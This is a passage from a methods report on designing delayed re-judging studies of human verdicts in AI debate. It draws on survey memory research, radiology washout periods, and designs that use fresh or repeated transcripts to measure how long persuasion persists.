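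On a fine scale, exact repeats offer one clue to copying. With the error in the running example, a judge who answers afresh has about a 3% chance of giving exactly the same rating out of 100 as before. If a fifth of judges repeat an unusual number such as 63, many of them are probably copying. Repeats of 50, 80 or 100 are weaker evidence, since people favour round numbers and the ends of a scale. This check also misses judges who remember the old rating only roughly. If every judge moved a quarter of the way from a fresh opinion back toward the first rating, there would be hardly any exact repeats, but the persistence ratio would be inflated as much as if a quarter of the judges had copied exactly.

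### How quickly people forget their answers

Survey researchers have tested memory by asking people to reproduce an earlier answer. A. van Meurs and Willem Saris published the best-known experiment in 1990. According to Schwarz and colleagues, 1,537 members of a Dutch panel rated political parties and public services on ten-point scales. About nine minutes later, between 57% and 72% reproduced their exact answer, depending on the question. Later papers often give the result as 70%, which Schwarz and colleagues describe as the average among people who said they remembered. After two weeks the figure was about 40%.

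Two newer experiments used an interval of about 20 minutes and scales from 0 to 10. Schwarz and colleagues asked 115 current and former students in Barcelona how easily they deal with important problems in their lives. After 127 other questions on average, 60% of them reproduced their answer. Rettig and colleagues asked 1,858 members of the German Internet Panel about the environment. The panel members reproduced 61% of their answers.

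*Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) provides the most useful evidence for a delayed study. In November 2018, 3,809 members of the same German panel each answered two questions on the environment, again on a scale from 0 to 10. Some judged what is true, such as how likely it is that they can help save the environment by buying environmentally friendly products. Others answered questions about their attitudes or behaviour. Four months later, the researchers showed them the same questions and asked whether they remembered their answers. Those who said yes repeated their earlier answers, and those who said no gave their best estimate of them.

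People claimed to remember the earlier verdict in 31% of cases. They were exactly right in 34% of those cases, compared with 27% when they said they had forgotten. People both claimed to remember and got the answer right in only 11% of all cases. Those who said they had forgotten were most often wrong by a single point. Those who claimed to remember were slightly more likely than the others to miss by five points or more, so some of them had a false memory.

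### Estimating memory from what people claim

People who have forgotten an answer can still reproduce it, because their opinion hasn't changed or they guess well. Van Meurs and Saris therefore used people who said they had forgotten as a baseline, and estimated the effect of memory as the difference between them and people who said they remembered. After four months, this difference was 7 percentage points (34% − 27%).

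The difference is smaller than the share of claimers who really remember, because some of those who remember would have matched their old answer anyway. Suppose a share c of the claimers remember, and the other claimers match their earlier answer at the baseline rate b. The claimers are then right c + (1 − c) × b of the time, which gives

c = gap / (1 − b)

After four months this is 0.07 / 0.73, so roughly 10% of the people who claimed to remember their answer actually did. Only 31% of people claimed to remember, so that is about 3% of everyone. The same calculation gives much higher figures for short intervals.

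| Interval | Study | Right, if they claimed to remember | Right, if they did not | Gap in points | Estimated share of everyone who remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | Van Meurs and Saris | 70% | 36% | 34 | about 40% |
| 20 minutes | Schwarz and colleagues | 66% | 49% | 17 | 22% |
| 20 minutes | Rettig and colleagues | 64% | 44% | 20 | 30% |
| 4 months | Rettig and Struminskaya | 34% | 27% | 7 | 3% |

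The baseline matters a great deal when a verdict has only two possible answers. Suppose judges who say they have forgotten their first verdict still match it 75% of the time, and half of those who say they remember really do. The second group will match 87.5% of the time, a gap of only 12.5 points. Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Melanie Revilla and Jan Karem Höhne, where 88% of people reproduced their answer on a five-point scale within one survey. The gap there was about as small as the one after four months in Germany. Rettig and Struminskaya suggest that the very high rate of correct answers in both groups could explain why it was so small.

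A more serious problem is that people with firm opinions may be more likely to claim that they remember their first verdict. Their answers are also more stable, so they will be right about it more often even if they remember nothing. Suppose half of the judges are firm and repeat their verdict 95% of the time, while the other half waver and repeat it 60% of the time. Nobody remembers the first verdict, but 80% of the firm judges and 30% of the waverers claim to. Those who claim to remember will be right 85% of the time, and the rest 68%.

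The German data contain signs of this. People who had chosen an end of the scale, which may indicate a strong opinion, were 16 points more likely to claim four months later that they remembered. When Rettig and Struminskaya controlled for extreme answers and other characteristics, the 7-point gap shrank to 2.5 points. This may overcorrect, because they also controlled for how certain people were of their recollection, and real memory is one thing that makes people certain. The gap could also be too small because, as Schwarz and colleagues point out, some people may deny remembering if they expect a "yes" to lead to more questions.

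All of these experiments asked people to reproduce an old answer, whereas a delayed re-judging study asks for a current one. Someone who remembers an old answer may not want to repeat it. Rettig and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out whether and how memory changes later answers. So the estimates in the table are better read as rough limits on accurate copying than as measurements of it.

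### Why a debate verdict may be easier to remember

Three per cent is probably too low an estimate for debate judges. To reproduce a survey answer, people had to choose the same point on an eleven-point scale, and many who missed were only one point off. A judge only needs to remember which side won, so on a scale divided at the middle, a judge who remembers an 8 as a 7 still remembers the verdict.

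A verdict for one side also resembles an extreme answer more than a moderate one, and people remember extreme answers better. In the 20-minute experiment by Rettig and colleagues, people who had chosen an end of the scale reproduced their answer 85% of the time, compared with 61% for all answers. Van Meurs and Saris suggested that extreme opinions matter more to the people who hold them, and that the end of a scale is easier to picture. After four months the advantage of extreme answers was much smaller, and disappeared for questions about behaviour.

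The kind of question matters too. A debate judge decides what is true, so the verdict is closest to the German panel's belief questions. These had the largest gap after four months, 34% against 23%, while the gaps for attitude and behaviour questions were 3 to 7 points. By the formula above, about 5% of people remembered their answers to belief questions.

Judging a debate is probably also more memorable than answering the panel's questions. Panel members spent 20 minutes or more on a long list of questions, only two of which were about the environment. A debate judge reads several turns of argument about one unusual subject and has to decide between the sides. People generally remember rare and distinctive events better than events that resemble many others. This advantage would shrink for judges who read debates every week, since they could easily confuse one debate with another. No study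 seems to have measured how well people remember a debate verdict, so these are reasons to expect better memory, but we can't say how much better.

### Washout periods in medicine

Radiologists and pathologists in research studies often read the same image twice, for example with and without help from a computer. Researchers usually leave a gap between the readings, called a washout period, hoping the reader will forget the case.

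The length of the gap varies widely. *Validation of digital microscopy* describes pathology studies with gaps ranging from a few days to many months. Most of the studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* waited between one week and six months, but four had no washout and another four did not report any precaution. *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy* used a six-week gap and notes that several pathology studies waited at least three weeks.

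These intervals mostly reflect custom. *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011) screened 11,247 abstracts for research on how the conditions of a study affect the reading of medical images, and included 12 studies. Eight of them had readers judge the same cases more than once. Only one justified the length of its gap, and it relied on anecdotal opinion.

The review found no evidence that memory biased the results, but it had very little evidence to draw on. Only one study had investigated memory specifically. Eight radiologists read a set of mammograms, some of which they had already read in their clinics 14 to 36 months earlier. Seven remembered none of them, and the eighth recognised one but misread it. On average, they did no better on the mammograms they had read before than on the others. The only test of a shorter gap was a two-week comparison in a study designed for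 another purpose, and it had too little data to detect a moderate effect. The review therefore gives some support for waiting more than a year, but almost none for waiting only two weeks.

In *Do physicians remember cases?*, Brunyé, Konold and colleagues tested gaps of 9 to 39 months. In the second phase, 48 trainee pathologists each examined five breast biopsies they had seen before and five new ones. Biopsies that were repeats for some trainees were new to others, so any difference between repeats and new cases could not come from some biopsies being easier. The trainees were no faster or more confident on the repeats and did not find them easier, and the same was true of those who returned after 9 to 14 months. These measures would probably detect familiarity, but they don't show whether the trainees repeated their earlier diagnoses, because a judge can copy a verdict without feeling more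 confident about it.

Medical images may also be easier to forget than debates. A radiologist sees many similar mammograms in a year, while a volunteer may only ever read one debate about mirror life. A washout period that works for mammograms could therefore be too short for debates.

### How long to wait

Waiting 20 minutes is clearly not enough, and two weeks seems too short to rely on. Four months is the shortest interval with good evidence of little remaining memory, at least for ordinary survey questions. Rettig and Struminskaya conclude that memory will have a negligible effect on panel surveys after that time, and that the two years suggested by the survey researcher Duane Alwin are probably longer than necessary. They found no difference in accuracy between people who returned after 91 days and those who took up to 150 days. However, people chose their own dates within the survey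 periods, so this comparison was not a proper test of the interval.

Many delayed studies would wait between two weeks and four months, including the running example with its four weeks. Schwarz and colleagues cite two studies that favour shorter waits. In one, health questionnaires were about equally reliable after two days and after two weeks, and the researchers considered either interval acceptable. But we would expect the same result if people remembered their answers as well after two weeks as after two days. In the other, a survey about leisure activities, earlier answers did not seem to affect later ones after two months.

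If memory were the only concern, a study of debate judges should therefore wait at least four months, and even then should check what the judges remember. A shorter study can still be worthwhile, but memory may inflate its persistence ratio. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. If a fifth of the participants had copied their earlier ratings, persistence among the rest would have been 25%. Hackenburg and colleagues waited 5 to 10 months and found that 14% remained. Memory could explain part of the difference between the two results, but so could real fading over the longer delay and differences between the experiments.

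Trying to speed up forgetting may backfire. Schwarz and colleagues gave half of their students a one-minute task straight after the question, intended to interfere with memory. The students had to decide whether sentences containing pieces of the question and its possible answers were grammatical. Later, 75% of these students claimed to remember their answer, compared with 58% of the others. They also reproduced it slightly more often (63% against 58%), a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that the sentences made the students think of their answer again. Van Meurs and Saris, by contrast, had found that memory effects disappeared sooner when the questions in between were on a similar topic. Until someone resolves this conflict, it seems safer not to send judges anything about the debate between waves.

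### Asking judges what they remember

Since the right interval is uncertain, researchers could ask the judges directly whether they remember their earlier verdict. The simplest recall prompt is "Which answer did you choose last time?", with a "don't know" option.

For most studies, it is better to ask judges to recall their earlier verdict after they have given the delayed one. A judge who is asked first will think about the old verdict while forming the new one, so the prompt may cause the copying that it is supposed to detect. Asking afterwards does not affect the delayed verdict, but it makes the recollection less trustworthy, because a judge who has just chosen B may assume that the earlier choice was also B. Researchers can also measure how much the prompt changes the verdicts by randomly choosing some judges to answer it first.

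Even a recall prompt at the end of a session can affect the next wave. Rettig and Struminskaya randomly assigned half of the panel to the earlier 20-minute test. Four months later, people who had taken it were about 4 to 6 points more likely to claim that they remembered their original answers, whether or not they had reproduced them correctly in that test. In a study with several delayed waves, it makes sense to save the recall prompts for the last one.

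People also tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. A 2009 study by Eva Jaspers and colleagues, summarised by Rettig and Struminskaya, asked people to recall attitudes they had expressed more than ten years earlier. Those who now had a more favourable view of homosexuality tended to report, wrongly, that they had been more favourable at the time. People should remember better after only a few weeks, but those who have forgotten their earlier opinion may still substitute their present one.

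Sorting judges by whether they recall their first verdict correctly can therefore be misleading. Suppose 30% of judges flip, nobody remembers the first verdict, and every judge assumes it was the same as the current one. The 70% who didn't flip will all "remember" correctly, and the 30% who flipped will all be wrong. A researcher would find a perfect correlation between correct recall and not flipping, which would look like evidence that judges had copied their first verdicts, even though none of them had.

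The judges who flipped are more informative. If a judge now chooses B and correctly reports having chosen A, the judge can't have inferred that report from their present view. Apart from lucky guesses, the share of flipping judges who report correctly therefore shows how many of them remember. This share probably understates memory among all judges, because those who remember are more likely to copy their earlier verdict and so less likely to flip.

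Researchers can also test whether judges recognise the debate at all, using decoys to allow for guessing. *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* describes such a test. Radiologists reported on ten chest X-rays without knowing their memory would be tested. At least 24 hours later they looked at 12 X-rays, without knowing how many were repeats, and said whether they remembered each patient. Only those who said yes were then asked for the patient's pseudonym and the case's position in the series. A debate study could likewise list several questions and ask judges which of them they had judged. If 80% picked the real one and 20% picked each decoy, about 75% would really recognise it, by the same correction for guessing as before.

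Asking judges why they chose their first verdict is less useful. *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* covers interviews in which doctors explain past decisions with the patient's record in front of them. Doctors who don't remember their reasoning tend to make up a plausible explanation afterwards, and sometimes mention things they never did. In one study, the researchers had to leave out several patients seen within the previous two weeks because the doctors couldn't recall whether they had discussed screening with them. A debate judge may similarly give a good reason for last month's verdict that they only thought of when asked.

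### Remembering the conversation but not the argument

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (University of Waterloo, 2025) suggests that remembering a persuasive conversation and remembering its content can relate differently to lasting attitude change. Participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which made utilitarian, deontological (duty-based), emotional or narrative arguments about legal kidney markets or free trade. The study measured their attitudes straight after the conversation and again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Most of the changes remained after one week. At seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had an effect, though across all argument types combined some change remained at eighteen weeks.

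People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more in the direction the chatbot argued for. How accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. One interpretation is that people keep the conclusion after they forget the reasons, especially if the experience made an impression. If so, a debate judge who can't recall any of the arguments may still hold the verdict sincerely, and a quiz about the arguments would be a poor predictor of whose verdict will last.

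Copying could also explain the result, since someone who remembers the conversation vividly may also remember the attitude they expressed at the end and try to be consistent with it. Causation could also run the other way, because a conversation may be more memorable if it changed someone's mind. A debate study could partly separate these explanations by asking separately about the verdict, the occasion and the arguments. If vividness still predicted a lasting change among judges who couldn't say which side they had chosen, copying would be an unlikely explanation.

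### Reminders and instructions

Researchers can control what judges remember instead of measuring it, by reminding a random half of them of their first verdict before asking for the delayed one. If the reminded judges flip less often than the others, knowledge of the old verdict is affecting the new one.

In dependent interviewing, survey researchers remind people of their previous answer and ask whether anything has changed. This reduces false reports of change, which is useful for facts such as someone's job. But Rettig and colleagues cite two studies in which people then reported too few changes, apparently because agreeing with the old answer was easier than thinking again. This is a serious drawback for a debate verdict, which is supposed to be a fresh judgment.

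Breast cancer screening offers a large-scale comparison, because two readers examine each mammogram and the second can sometimes see the first's decision. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, when the first reader wanted to call the woman back for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0% of the time after seeing it. When the first reader saw no need for more tests, seeing the decision made almost no difference. These second readers saw a colleague's decision, which may carry real information about the case, so it's hard to say whether a judge's own earlier verdict would have a stronger or weaker effect.

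A reminder can also help estimate how many judges would flip if nobody copied. Suppose that figure is 30%, and 60% of judges remember their first verdict unaided. Of the judges who know their first verdict and would otherwise flip, two thirds repeat it instead. Without a reminder, 18% of all judges flip, as in the copying model above. A recall prompt afterwards shows that this 18% consists of 12% who had forgotten their first verdict and 6% who remembered it. With a reminder, all judges know their first verdict, and 10% flip.

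The researchers see only the 12%, the 6% and the 10%. Knowledge of the first verdict prevents the same proportion of flips in both groups, so judges who remember unaided account for 6 / 10, or 60%, of the flips that would happen without copying. The 12% must then be the remaining 40% of them:

flip rate without copying = 12% / (1 − 6% / 10%) = 30%

Unlike the comparison between claimers and non-claimers, the calculation still works if judges who remember have firmer opinions than those who forget. But it assumes that a reminder affects judges exactly as much as their own memory does. If the reminder has a stronger effect and only 8% of the reminded judges flip, the formula gives 48% instead of 30%. Correct guesses by judges who have forgotten would also make the estimate too high. The estimate is also very imprecise in small studies. With 400 judges in each group, chance alone could easily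 produce an estimate of 22% or 48%. With 4,000 in each group, typical estimates would fall between about 27% and 34%.

A simpler idea is to tell judges to ignore their old answer. In an experiment published in 1992, the psychologist Stuart McKelvie had people answer the same set of questions again after 17 to 25 days. He told some to use their memory of their earlier answers and discouraged others from doing so. The instructions made almost no difference to how reliable the answers were. Since even encouraging people to use their memory had little effect, perhaps they remembered few of their answers, in which case the experiment can't show whether telling people to ignore an answer they do remember works. McKelvie also used cognitive tasks, which people can often work out again. Judges returning to a debate question no longer have the evidence in front of them, so they may rely more on their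 old verdict.

An instruction such as "Please tell us what you think now, even if it differs from what you said before" is easy to add and might reassure judges who worry about looking inconsistent. It can't make them forget their earlier verdict, and it could remind some of them that they gave one. Researchers who use it should give it to a random half of the judges, or they won't know whether it had an effect.

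None of these prompts can recover the verdict that a copying judge would otherwise have given. Excluding everyone who claims to remember removes the firm judges along with the copiers, which can inflate the flip rate. In the earlier example with firm and wavering judges, where nobody remembered anything, 22.5% of all judges flipped, compared with 32% of those who did not claim to remember. To get a delayed verdict that doesn't depend on the old one, researchers have to give judges something new to consider, such as a fresh transcript, or use a late-verdict group, which has no earlier verdict to remember.

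## Judging again from the same transcript, a fresh one or none

When judges return for the second session, researchers can show them the question alone, the original transcript, a new debate on the same question, or a different question that falls under the same general claim. Delayed verdicts measure different things in each case, so readers cannot interpret a persistence figure without knowing what the judges saw.

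### The question alone

In question-only re-judging, the judge sees the question and the two possible answers, but no transcript. The delayed verdict shows what the judge believes unaided some weeks after the debate. This version suits the persistence ratio best. It also matches most persuasion experiments, where participants rate the same statement again without a second conversation.

Without a transcript, the judge isn't persuaded again in the second session, but a judge who has forgotten the arguments has no way to review them. This version is therefore the most vulnerable to judges copying their first verdict. It also adds noise, because a judge who has forgotten the evidence has a p closer to 0.5.

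### The same transcript

In same-transcript re-judging, the judge rereads the original debate before answering. The delayed verdict measures whether the same person reaches the same conclusion twice from the same evidence. This is useful to a developer who trains a model on individual verdicts, because if many judges change their verdicts after rereading the same text, the labels depend on something other than the debate. Repeated annotation works the same way, so its figure of about 75% self-agreement applies better to this version than to the others.

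Re-judging from the same transcript can't show how much of the debate's effect lasts, because rereading repeats the original persuasion. In the running example, the debate group falls from 55 to 49 over four weeks. If rereading brought it back to 55, the persistence ratio would be 100%, even though 60% of the effect had faded before the judges reread the transcript. The transcript also cues memory, so a judge who had forgotten the whole debate may recognise an odd phrase and then remember siding with the debater who used it.

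Comparing this version with question-only re-judging can still be informative. Suppose a random half of the returning judges reread the debate and average 54, while the others average 49. Rereading has restored 5 of the 6 lost points. It would probably not so easily persuade judges who had thought the arguments over and rejected them, so the result would suggest that most of the fading was forgetting. But it would be weak evidence if many judges had remembered their first verdict while rereading.

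### A fresh transcript

In fresh-transcript re-judging, the judge reads an unseen debate on the same question. Researchers can produce one by running the same two AI systems again. The delayed verdict is the judge's decision after reading this second debate. If it often differs from the first verdict, the outcome may depend on how the debaters happened to argue on one occasion, which matters for oversight.

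Judges who get a fresh transcript have less reason to copy their earlier verdict, because they have new arguments to weigh. They still might, since new material can remind people of an old case. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, the repeated cases were different X-rays of the same patients, and half of the radiologists returned within 35 hours. They said they remembered the patient in 50.0% of these cases, but also in 20.2% of cases with patients they had never seen. The usual correction for guessing puts real recognition at about 37%. A delayed debate study would wait much longer, which should reduce recognition, but its judges would see exactly the same question twice.

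The main drawback of a fresh transcript is its own persuasive effect. Suppose the debate group would average 49 without any transcript, but a fresh one raises the average to 57. Researchers who compared this with the first average of 55 would conclude that the original effect had grown. If the fresh debate had gone badly for that answer, the average might be 42, and they would conclude that the effect had reversed. In both cases, the first debate's effect has faded by the same amount.

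### Separating the first debate's influence from the second's

Researchers can solve this problem by varying the first debate and keeping the second one the same:

1. They prepare two debates on the same question, one that tends to lead judges to answer A and one that tends to lead them to answer B. Both debates have a debater on each side, but a different side argues better in each. The researchers can find such a pair by trying several debates on other people.
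2. They randomly assign each judge to one of the two debates and collect a first verdict.
3. After the delay, every judge reads the same fresh transcript and gives a delayed verdict.

Suppose the judges choose A as often as this:

| First debate | First verdict for A | Delayed verdict for A |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured A | 65% | 56% |
| Favoured B | 45% | 52% |
| Difference | 20 points | 4 points |

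Four points of the original 20-point difference remain, or 20%. The fresh transcript alone can't explain the remaining difference, because both groups read it. With only the first group, the researchers would have seen a fall from 65% to 56% without knowing whether it came from fading or from the new debate.

The 4-point difference reflects every remaining effect of the first debate, including judges copying their first verdict. If a fifth of the judges repeated their first verdict from memory and the first debate had no other influence, the difference would also be 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. So a recall prompt after the delayed verdict is still worthwhile.

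The design also needs many judges. With 400 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −3 to 11, which is compatible with no carry-over and with carry-over of more than half. A study would need about 2,400 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points. Comparing average ratings instead of verdicts could reduce that number by roughly a third if the ratings are roughly normally distributed and centred near 50.

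### Why the answer can differ from question-only persistence

The same judges might have shown a difference of 8 points, or 40%, if the researchers had asked the question alone. If each judge gives equal weight to an existing view and to the fresh transcript, the two groups' existing views count for only half of the new judgment, so a difference of 8 points shrinks to about 4. The difference is smaller because the judges are also relying on the fresh transcript, not because the effect of the first debate has faded faster.

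A fresh transcript can also make the difference larger. A judge whose first debate discussed Concorde at length may have forgotten the argument, but a passing mention in the fresh transcript may remind them of all of it. The same mention may mean very little to a judge from the other group.

A very one-sided transcript makes the carry-over harder to see in the verdicts. With the spread of ratings in the running example, two groups that average 52.5 and 47.5 would choose A about 54% and 46% of the time, a difference of 9 percentage points before rounding. If the fresh transcript raises everyone's rating by 20 points, the groups' average ratings still differ by 5 points, but 84% and 78% would choose A. That difference is only 6 percentage points because fewer judges are near the dividing line. Fresh transcripts that split judges about evenly are therefore the most useful, and the study should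 record ratings as well as verdicts.

The more useful figure depends on the purpose. A developer who plans to hold a second debate on important questions would want to know how much the first debate still sways the judges during the second. Someone who worries about lasting changes in public opinion would learn more from re-judging with no transcript, because most people never get a second debate.

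### Why one fresh transcript is not enough

Debates on the same question differ in strength, for instance when one debater finds a telling example that another misses. In the earlier example of selecting the strongest debates, true effects varied between debates with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a study compares one original debate with one fresh debate, the difference in their strengths has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is almost as large as the 6-point fall in the running example. Recruiting more judges doesn't reduce this standard deviation, because they all read the same two texts. Averaging over eight original and eight fresh debates reduces it to 2 points.

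Using the same fresh transcript for both groups removes the simplest part of this problem, since its average influence is the same in both. But the amount that carries over may still depend on the transcript. Suppose it averages 4 points across all the fresh debates the AI systems might produce, with a standard deviation of 3. A study with one fresh transcript could then easily find anything from −2 to 10 points, however many judges it had. With nine transcripts, the likely range is 2 to 6. The researchers can split the same judges between the transcripts, so the extra work is mainly producing and checking the debates. They need several pairs of original debates for the same reason, and several questions if they want to draw conclusions about debate in general.

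The numbers 4 and 3 are invented, and a real study would have to estimate them. Carro and colleagues generated 200 debates, but these seem to be one debate on each of 100 questions, shown in two speaking orders, so we can't use them to estimate how much two separate debates on one question would differ.

Counterbalancing is an easier precaution when there are only two transcripts. Half of the judges read X first and Y second, and the other half read them in the opposite order, so neither debate always has the advantage of coming second. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 radiology experiments and found 68 in which memory of earlier images could have affected the results. Only 22 of the 68 used counterbalancing, while 14 showed the conditions in the same order to every reader. Counterbalancing spreads the effects of memory evenly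 over the two transcripts but doesn't remove them, and whichever debate comes second still persuades the judge.

### A related question

After the delay, researchers can ask the judge a new question under the same general claim, so the judge has no earlier answer to copy. The delayed verdict then measures whether the debate changed a broader belief.

Carro and colleagues tested this without a delay. Each of their topics has a true and a false general claim, with ten specific questions underneath. For example, a judge might first say whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported exploratory research, and then read a debate on that question. The judge would then answer a different question, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The researchers told the debaters to argue consistently with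 the general claims, so a judge who became convinced that supersonic airliners existed should have found the second question easier.

Of the 89 judges in this condition, 45 (50.6%) answered the first question correctly before the debate and 52 (58.4%) answered the related question correctly afterwards. The whole gain came from the 48 judges who had started with the false general belief. Their correct answers rose from 15 to 23, while those of the other 41 judges fell from 30 to 29.

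Carro and colleagues report a p-value of 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, but it tests whether 58.4% is better than guessing, not whether accuracy rose. The questions before and after the debate were different, so some of the change could be because the second set was easier. As in the main experiment, there was no control group. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because accuracy afterwards was nearly the same as among judges who answered the debated question again. However, the confidence interval for that comparison runs from −15.0 to 13.3 percentage points, and the other judges had started with lower accuracy. The design seems promising, but this first test of it is inconclusive.

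Asking a related question also makes the measured effect smaller. Before the debates, judges' specific answers matched their general beliefs about 67% of the time across the human experiments. If this holds equally for true and false beliefs, judges with the true general belief get a specific question right 67% of the time, and the other judges get it right 33% of the time. A debate that corrected the general belief of 20 judges in every 100 would then raise accuracy on a related question by only about 7 points. A study would need about 800 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase right after the debate. If 40% of the effect remained after the delay, the study would need about 5,000 in each group. Asking each judge several related questions would reduce these numbers, but not in proportion to the number of questions, because one judge's answers tend to be right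 or wrong together.

Because related questions can't reveal flips, they suit a study of lasting changes in belief better than a study of training labels.

### Repeated and new items in a three-country experiment

Whether a question was old or new affected the conclusions of a large experiment on correcting misinformation. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. One photograph of Amish people at a 2020 parade in Ohio appeared with a claim about Amish voter registration in Pennsylvania in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that led them through a five-step check, a written explanation, links to sources, or a control condition with unrelated news. The main outcome was discernment, a score from 1 to 5 for how accurately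 participants judged the claims.

The chatbot group scored 3.27 immediately afterwards and the control group 3.21, a small but statistically significant difference. The explanation and the links had no clear effect on discernment, although all three corrections made people less willing to share false claims. A week later, just over 2,000 participants judged items without help. The chatbot group's score fell by 0.10 relative to the control group's change over the week (p = 0.09), while the other two groups' scores hardly changed. If the decline is real, it eliminated the chatbot group's initial advantage.

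Some participants saw an item in the second wave that they had already seen in the first, and others saw only new ones. The researchers split the results accordingly:

- In the United States, all three corrected groups seemed to improve on repeated items, by 0.45 to 0.58 points more than the control group. On new items there was no clear difference.
- In India, the chatbot group declined by a similar amount on repeated and new items.
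- In Singapore, the chatbot group declined on repeated items only.

Jaidka and colleagues conclude that the American improvement came from repetition rather than a lasting effect of the corrections, because it was about the same size in all three groups and absent on new items. Without the new items, the American results might have looked like evidence that people had learned to recognise false captions.

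But a general benefit of seeing an item twice can't fully explain the improvement, because the control group saw repeated items too and any shared benefit would have cancelled out. The corrected groups had also learned the original captions, and some participants may have remembered them. The improvement may also be due to chance. The groups with repeated items were small, and all three comparisons used the same control participants, so if those few people happened to do badly in the second wave, all three corrections would seem to have worked. The split was also made after the fact, and a test for differences between countries found none, so the countries may not need separate explanations.

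If American participants did remember the corrections, that would be a confound in a study of whether people learn to judge new claims. In a study of whether a verdict lasts, remembering why a particular claim is false is part of what the researchers want to measure. A debate study could therefore ask both returning judges and the control group the old question and a related new one. An effect on both questions would suggest that a broader belief had changed, while an effect on the old question alone would point to something specific to it, such as memory of the arguments or of the verdict.

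### Sequential and independent reading

Radiology researchers face a similar choice when they test whether software helps doctors read images. In sequential reading, the doctor judges an image without the software and then immediately again with it. In independent reading, a washout period separates the two judgments. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, the four studies without a washout period were sequential and let readers revise their first answers.

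Separate sessions give readers time to forget, but they also add variance. In one experiment, eight readers scored 300 chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of a lung nodule, with and without a processed version that made the bones less visible. When they gave both scores in one sitting, the agreement between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 means identical scores. When the scores came from separate readings, it was 0.72, whether or not five months had passed. In 14 cases, a reader gave a lesion the maximum score in one reading and missed it completely in another.

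If scores have the same variance σ² both times and correlation r, then

variance of the change = 2σ²(1 − r)

This gives 0.20σ² for a correlation of 0.90 and 0.56σ² for 0.72. Measuring the average change with the same precision would therefore take about 2.8 times as many independent readings. In the experiment, the processed images improved accuracy in both designs, and the designs did not differ significantly. Some radiology researchers therefore prefer sequential reading because it takes less time and has more statistical power.

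This preference doesn't carry over to delayed re-judging. Radiologists want to measure the effect of an aid, so it helps if everything else about the two judgments stays the same, including what the reader remembers. In a debate study, a high correlation between first and delayed verdicts may come from the memory that researchers want to exclude. Asking again after ten minutes would give precise results, but they would measure the wrong thing. Separate sessions give judges time to forget but add variance, so the study needs more judges or more questions.

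Some studies combine the two designs. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read every case in two sessions a month apart. In each session they read first without software and then with it, using a different version in each session. The researchers compared only readings from the same session, but did not statistically control for the effects of seeing the cases repeatedly.

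A debate study could borrow this arrangement for its second session by having judges answer the question alone, then read a fresh transcript and answer again. The first answer would measure persistence, and the change between the two would measure the new debate's influence. Judges who have just committed to an answer may resist the new arguments. Researchers can check for this by letting a random half of the judges go straight to the fresh transcript.

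### Practical controls

Speaking order can affect a verdict. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges may favour the second speaker when one debater can reply to the other within a round. They also made a second version of each debate with the order of the arguments swapped. A delayed study should balance the order within each session. Otherwise, if the debater for A speaks first in the original transcript and second in the fresh one, some flips may come from the change in speaking order.

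Fresh transcripts should match the originals in length and number of turns. Carro and colleagues set a word limit for each turn, which helps with this, and wrote true and false statements of similar length and detail. Matching the evidence is harder. *Validation of digital microscopy* recommends giving pathologists the same information at each reading, but a fresh debate with the same facts is close to a reread, and one with entirely new facts may be much stronger or weaker than the original. A reasonable compromise is to give the debaters the same list of facts for every debate and let them choose which to use and write new arguments. The researchers can then count how many facts each side used.

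A judge may also remember choosing the first answer on the screen without remembering what it said. If the researchers swap the positions of the answers for a random half of the judges in the second session, judges who repeat their earlier choice by position will produce extra flips in the swapped group.

If judges see a fresh transcript the second time, the recognition check with decoys should cover transcripts as well as questions. Researchers should ask separately whether the judge has seen the question before and whether the judge has read this debate before. The correct answers are yes to the first and no to the second. Judges who say yes to both may be confusing the two debates, so researchers should put less trust in their recollections of the first debate.

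## Judges who do not return

Researchers get delayed verdicts only from judges who return for the second session. Losing participants between sessions, called attrition, always makes a study less precise. It can also bias the result if the judges who stay away differ from those who return. The greatest risk to the comparison between groups is differential attrition, where the debate and control groups lose different numbers or kinds of judges.

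### What the loss depends on

Statisticians classify missing answers by what determines whether they are missing:

- The loss may be random. A judge falls ill or changes email address, for reasons that have nothing to do with the debate or the judge's views. The returning judges are then a fair sample of the whole group. Statisticians call such answers "missing completely at random".
- The loss may depend on traits that the researchers recorded. Perhaps younger judges return less often, but at any given age the judges who return have the same views, on average, as those who don't. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to the young judges who did return. The technical term, confusingly, is "missing at random".
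- The loss may depend on the delayed verdict itself. A judge who now thinks the first verdict was foolish ignores the invitation, and nothing in the records from the first wave sets this judge apart from the others. These answers are "missing not at random", and reweighting can't fully correct for them.

Researchers can't rule out the last possibility from their data, because the verdicts they would need are missing. They can make it less likely by recording more about the judges. If judges who dislike a debate are more likely both to change their minds and not to return, researchers can record that dislike by asking judges how much they liked the debate right after their first verdict.

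### How a debate could cause it

A debate gives judges reasons to stay away that a control group doesn't have. A judge who chose the wrong side and later read about Concorde may not want to be reminded of the mistake. Others may have found the debaters manipulative or the arguments tedious. But a debate can also bring people back, for instance if they enjoyed it or want to find out whether they were right.

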